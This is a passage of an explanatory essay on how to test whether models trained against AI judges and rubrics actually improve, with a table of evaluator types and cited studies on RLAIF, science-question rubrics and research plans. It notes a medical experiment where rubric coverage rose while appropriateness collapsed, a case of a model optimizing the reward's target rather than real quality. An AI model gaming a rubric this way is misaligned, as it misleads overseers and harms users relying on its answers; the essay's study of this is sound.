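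In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a revision that relies more on the model's judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the revision similar to the old version in philosophy and practice.

### When a test with people is circular

If competent people who have never seen the training criteria prefer the trained model's answers, the training worked for those tasks, even if the judge agreed poorly with people beforehand. The study by Lee and colleagues provides evidence of this kind for RLAIF, since its evaluators apparently had no written criteria. But their preferences apply only to the models they tested, and don't show that the judge shares their values or that more training with the same reward would keep improving the answers.

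The test is circular if the evaluators use the training rubric. They can then confirm that the model learned to satisfy the rubric, but not that satisfying it made the answers better.

| Who grades the trained model | Can expose a judge's mistakes | Can expose a faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge, with the training rubric | No | No |
| Another AI judge, with the training rubric | Yes, unless it makes the same mistakes | No |
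| People, with the training rubric | Yes | No, if they stick to it |
| Competent people, without the rubric | Yes | Yes |

Many results come from the upper rows of the table. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model on science questions with a small judge raised its rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. In a manual check, 90.9% of human verdicts, weighted by importance, matched the GPT-4o labels used as the standard for judges. But that check covered prepared answers from a different dataset, and most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. The higher rubric score shows that the training optimized its target, but in the medical experiment a similar rise in coverage accompanied the collapse in appropriateness.

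The research-plan study falls between the last two rows. The experts gave their overall verdicts before they saw the ten rubric items, and were told not to change those verdicts afterwards. But before judging the plans, they had read five criteria that resemble the guidelines in the reward. The research goal also stated some of the requirements that the rubric checked. Part of the 70% preference could therefore come from shared instructions. Still, the experts did not approve of everything the reward had encouraged, since they found the trained model's plans less feasible and less clear. Asking a second group of experts to choose between the plans after reading only the research goal would show how much the criteria influenced the first group.

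Using the same rubric makes sense when the aim is compliance, as with the moderation policies described earlier. For advice or writing, evaluators need enough expertise to recognize a good answer, because judging without a rubric also has faults. Length partly swayed the lawyers who compared answers without one, and a worried parent might find a 10,900-character reply about a baby's fever reassuringly thorough. Physicians choosing between whole answers without a rubric would be the right evaluators for the medical experiment, but so far only AI judges have made that comparison.
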